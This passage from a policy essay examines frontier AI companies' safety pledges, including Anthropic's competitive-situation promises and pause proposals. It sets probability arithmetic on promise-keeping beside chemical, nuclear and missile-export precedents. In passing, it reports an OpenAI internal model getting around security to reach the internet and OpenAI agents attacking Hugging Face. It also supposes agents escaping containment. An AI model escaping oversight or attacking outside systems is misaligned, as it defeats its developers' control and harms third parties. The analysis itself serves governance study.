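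The gap between what Anthropic recommends for every developer and what it promises to do itself is widest on security. It thinks every developer whose models could replace scarce weapons specialists or automate AI research should protect the weights at roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels, enough to resist most attacks by capable states. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could replace weapons specialists, and ambitious security research for models that could automate AI research. Part of the reason is practical. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that the fifth level is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

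An appendix to the policy describes what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| All close competitors can make such an argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
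| A close competitor is careless | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

The first two rows apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated research. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen doesn't trigger them, regardless of where competitors stand. Summit hosts had most reason to worry about the fourth situation, and Anthropic doesn't commit to a particular response there.

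Anthropic did attach procedural requirements to this freedom. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risk that competitors already create, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its rivals' and acknowledge any significant risk in absolute terms, so readers would at least know if the company had released a model it considered dangerous.

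In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company broke promises many people had relied on to make important decisions. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because it had promised to stop can't undo that choice. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep a commitment it won't follow in practice, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points can be right. A promise that its maker expects to break misleads everyone, but Anthropic should have admitted the constraint in 2023, before its promise influenced employees and governments.

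### How much a company can do by stopping alone

In June 2026 Anthropic argued for a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* summarises its argument that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. Even a joint pause would be fragile. The company wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" (Quartz, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had published its own position that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw no chance of a slowdown because "Elon Musk would never slow down."

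Both companies have since slowed down without waiting for Musk. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around its security to reach the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It wanted time to protect its weights better and improve alignment, and was moving more than 100 people from the teams that build models to safety and security work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which counts against the idea that investors will punish any delay, although one morning's trading in a newly listed company proves little about what they want.

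A six-week delay is also much easier than a halt. A developer three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still lead. The argument about futility therefore applies only once the pause approaches the length of the lead, and it gets stronger with each week after that.

Anthropic's waiting period shows roughly how much a company will do when its competitors don't have to do the same. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, about a sixth to a quarter of the proposed legal requirement. The trial is not yet part of the company's framework, but Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan.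 15, 2027* (2026).

Competition can also push standards up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism is plausible where skilled staff are scarce and care about safety, but it works less well for measures that recruits can't see or that would cost a company more than a few hires are worth.

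Amodei accepts that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which is a bad bargain if the best current practices are still far from adequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can raise standards from second place.

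### When many promises have to hold at once

Suppose each developer keeps a particular promise with a chance of 95%, whatever the others do. That is a generous assumption for a costly promise. The chance that all *n* developers keep it is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times:

- all six signatories of the White House accord: 0.95^6 ≈ 0.74
- all 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments: 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

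With 20 signatories, at least one breach is more likely than not, even though each company is quite reliable. For a 95% chance that all 20 keep their commitments, each would have to be 99.7% reliable. Repetition raises the risk further. If each of the six accord companies faces the same temptation with three models a year, there are 18 opportunities for a breach, and the chance of a year without one falls to about 40%.

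These numbers affect what a careful developer does, as well as what an observer should expect. In the earlier two-player game, a developer held back if it thought there was at least a two-thirds chance that its rival would too. Suppose now that holding back is worthwhile only if every other developer does it. With six developers, the chance that the other five all hold back is 0.95^5, or 0.77, so a careful developer holds back. With twenty, the chance falls to 0.95^19, or 0.38, so it races. It switches to racing once there are nine developers. Anthropic's second competitive promise has the same structure because it depends on strong evidence about *all* its close competitors, which becomes harder to get with each new company at the frontier.

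Real developers are not independent. If the same event tempts all of them, such as a rival's sudden lead, their promises will tend to hold or fail together. In the extreme case, all 20 keep their word 95% of the time and all 20 break it the other 5%. Breaches then happen on fewer occasions, but each is much worse because it involves every developer. Clauses tied to rivals' conduct push the industry toward this extreme, since one company's breach releases another from its promise.

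### When one defector is enough

The chance that everyone complies matters only if a single breach would cause the harm. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) illustrated such a case with an island whose farmers each build a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so raising any other dike adds no protection.

If one company publishes the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, caution at nineteen other companies doesn't make that model any less useful to the novice. The same goes for an AI system that escapes its developer's control and can keep spreading. Preventing these dangers depends on every company keeping its commitments. If each of twenty companies independently has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them will is about 36%. A promise that covers most of the industry may therefore protect the public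 very little.

For other harms, each company's risk adds to the total. Suppose six developers run similar tests on their agents, and each has a similar chance of an agent escaping and damaging another firm's computers. If five of them improve their containment until escapes almost stop, expected damage falls by nearly five sixths, even if the sixth changes nothing. The internal controls in the White House accord mostly address harms of this kind, which is one reason the accord could be worth having even if a signatory ignores it.

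Filters against misuse fall between these two cases. If 60 people seek help with a crime, ten from each of six companies' models, and five of the companies have good filters, the filters stop 50 people as long as nobody switches. If everyone who is refused moves to the sixth company, the filters stop nobody. Casual offenders probably give up more often than determined ones, so the filters work best against the people who were least likely to succeed. They also delay misuse of new capabilities when the sixth company lags behind the others.

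### Dangers that fall outside the promises

Each company judges its own models against its own threshold, and no one adds up the risk across companies. If each of 20 developers accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and never exceeded it, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2% a year and 18% over a decade. A government might tolerate the one-in-a-thousand risk from a single firm but not the 18% risk to the country. An attacker can also combine models, planning with one and writing code with another, so that neither developer sees enough to recognise the danger. A company could report on such risks, as Anthropic promises to do when it relies on comparisons with competitors, but only a government could set a limit for the industry and divide it among the companies.

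Most of the earliest commitments covered models being prepared for public release, but some of the most valuable use of a new model now happens inside the company. The Next Web reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Competition makes this gap in coverage worse. A company that delays a release for safety reasons loses customers for a while, but it may gain a technical lead over its rivals if its researchers can use the model in the meantime. Strict rules on release and loose rules on internal use therefore encourage companies to keep their most capable models internal, where outsiders know least about them.

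Some frameworks have started to cover internal use. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those the company has already analysed publicly. The 30 days begin only when the company reaches that conclusion, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline. The waiting period Anthropic is now trying is more direct, because it keeps the model out of research on its successors while staff examine the model.

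A pledge also leaves out companies that declined to sign or were founded after governments collected signatures. Safe Superintelligence, an American company, started a month after the Seoul summit and never signed the commitments made there. Most of China's leading developers haven't signed them either, although Zhang and colleagues report that five companies joined the 2025 version of the separate Chinese commitments. A non-signatory can gain by selling what more cautious companies hold back. A pledge among the leaders may still matter more than their share of all AI companies suggests, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that few outsiders can keep up. But the most important outsiders are those that can follow within months, and several of them publish their models' weights.

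### The chemical industry's pledge

The closest precedent with good data is from the chemical industry. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Members had to follow codes on pollution, accidents, transport and relations with neighbours. For more than a decade, members reported on their own compliance, and the association expelled nobody for ignoring the codes.

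Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's inventory of toxic releases for about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

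That result leaves open whether joining made a company worse or whether slow improvers chose to join. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to separate the two in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data from 1988 to 2001 on about 3,300 plants owned by some 1,760 companies. They corrected statistically for companies' choice to join and compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% on average, while plants in the sample were cutting theirs by around 4% a year. One plausible explanation is that membership gave companies some protection from critics and regulators without anyone checking what they actually did.

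The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In a companion study of nearly 3,000 plants over the same years, they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. Accidents are rare, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact figure. The contrast makes sense because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its workers, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

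If AI companies behave the same way, their pledges should work better against stolen weights and runaway agents than against a model that helps a stranger make a weapon. Both studies cover only the years before the chemical industry made outside certification compulsory in the mid-2000s, so they are evidence about pledges without checks, such as the Seoul commitments.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

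The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened the American companies that ran nuclear plants into creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and all of them joined. Roughly every two years, INPO staff and engineers from other companies spend about two weeks at each plant watching how people work. They grade the plant from 1 to 5, and the company's chief executive hears the grade in front of other chief executives.

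The nuclear operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes each operator contribute up to a fixed sum, now more than $150 million per reactor, if the cost of an accident anywhere in the country exceeds the plant owner's insurance. Joseph Rees named his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could finish the whole industry.

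Even this was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its managers did not act. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the company's directors a damning letter, and the company's top executives soon left. The company listened to INPO only after a regulator had used its power to close the plant.

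Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by 2000. The regulator was also tightening its rules then, so no one can credit INPO with all of the improvement. Researchers also can't compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did, because every operator was a member.

INPO keeps its reports from the public, as do the confidential audits under the White House accord. But INPO's grades reach competitors, an insurer and a regulator's inspectors, all of whom can penalize a bad operator, whereas an AI auditor's report goes to the directors of the company that hired the auditor.

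### States that agreed not to sell missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime shows how much states can coordinate without a treaty. Seven rich countries set it up in 1987 to stop the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, and it now has 35 members. They agreed to a strong presumption against exporting any system that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Each member applies the rule through its own export laws, and there are no inspectors. Since 1990, US law has also imposed sanctions on foreign companies that trade in technology the regime covers.

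The regime worked best where a buyer depended on members for parts. Argentina had been developing its Condor II missile with Egypt and Iraq as partners and with help from European firms. It gave up the missile in the early 1990s, after heavy American pressure and tighter export controls had made the project hard to finish. The regime did much less to restrain suppliers outside the group. North Korea sold missiles to Iran, Pakistan and Syria. China promised in the 1990s to observe the guidelines but never became a member.

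Members also faced pressure from competition. The guidelines covered large drones as well as missiles, and by the late 2010s China was selling armed drones to countries that the United States had turned down. The United States asked the other members to relax the rule for slower aircraft but could not get their unanimous consent. In July 2020 it announced that it would apply the looser interpretation anyway. A founding member had thus loosened its own commitment in response to a competitor, as OpenAI's clause allows.

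### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

| Condition | Responsible Care, before certification | INPO | Missile regime | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who could cause the harm takes part | No | Yes | Most suppliers, with serious exceptions | No |
| Competent outsiders check | No | Yes, at every plant | States watch exports, without inspections | At a few companies, on terms they set |
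| A breach is expensive | Hardly | Insurance, peers and a regulator | Export laws and American sanctions | Potentially in Europe; small fines in California |
| The line is clear | Codes of practice | Detailed grades | 500 kg and 300 km | Each company draws its own |
| Breaking ranks brings little gain | Some savings | Yes, for most of its history | Varies by sale | No |

Some of these gaps would be easier to close than others. Companies could agree on tests and incident definitions fairly quickly, and a clear threshold can be useful even if it is imperfect. The 500-kilogram payload threshold in missile export controls was based on a rough estimate of the weight of an early nuclear warhead, and a missile carrying 450 kilograms is still dangerous. But an export official could apply the threshold without asking the manufacturer what it considered dangerous.

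The nuclear industry's insurance would be harder to copy. An insurer can set a premium for a reactor because it knows what reactors cost and has decades of records of their failures. Nobody has such records for a model that might help start an epidemic, and the losses could exceed what any insurer could pay. A law could still make developers share liability up to a fixed amount, as nuclear operators do, which would give each developer a reason to care about the weakest safeguards in the industry.

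AI developers already bear some of the consequences of each other's failures. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California's attorney general turned his attention to Anthropic as well, and European officials questioned both companies. But unlike AI developers, most nuclear operators were local monopolies when they learned that they shared this kind of risk. An operator that shut a reactor for repairs lost money but not customers, and the engineer who inspected it did not work for a competitor.
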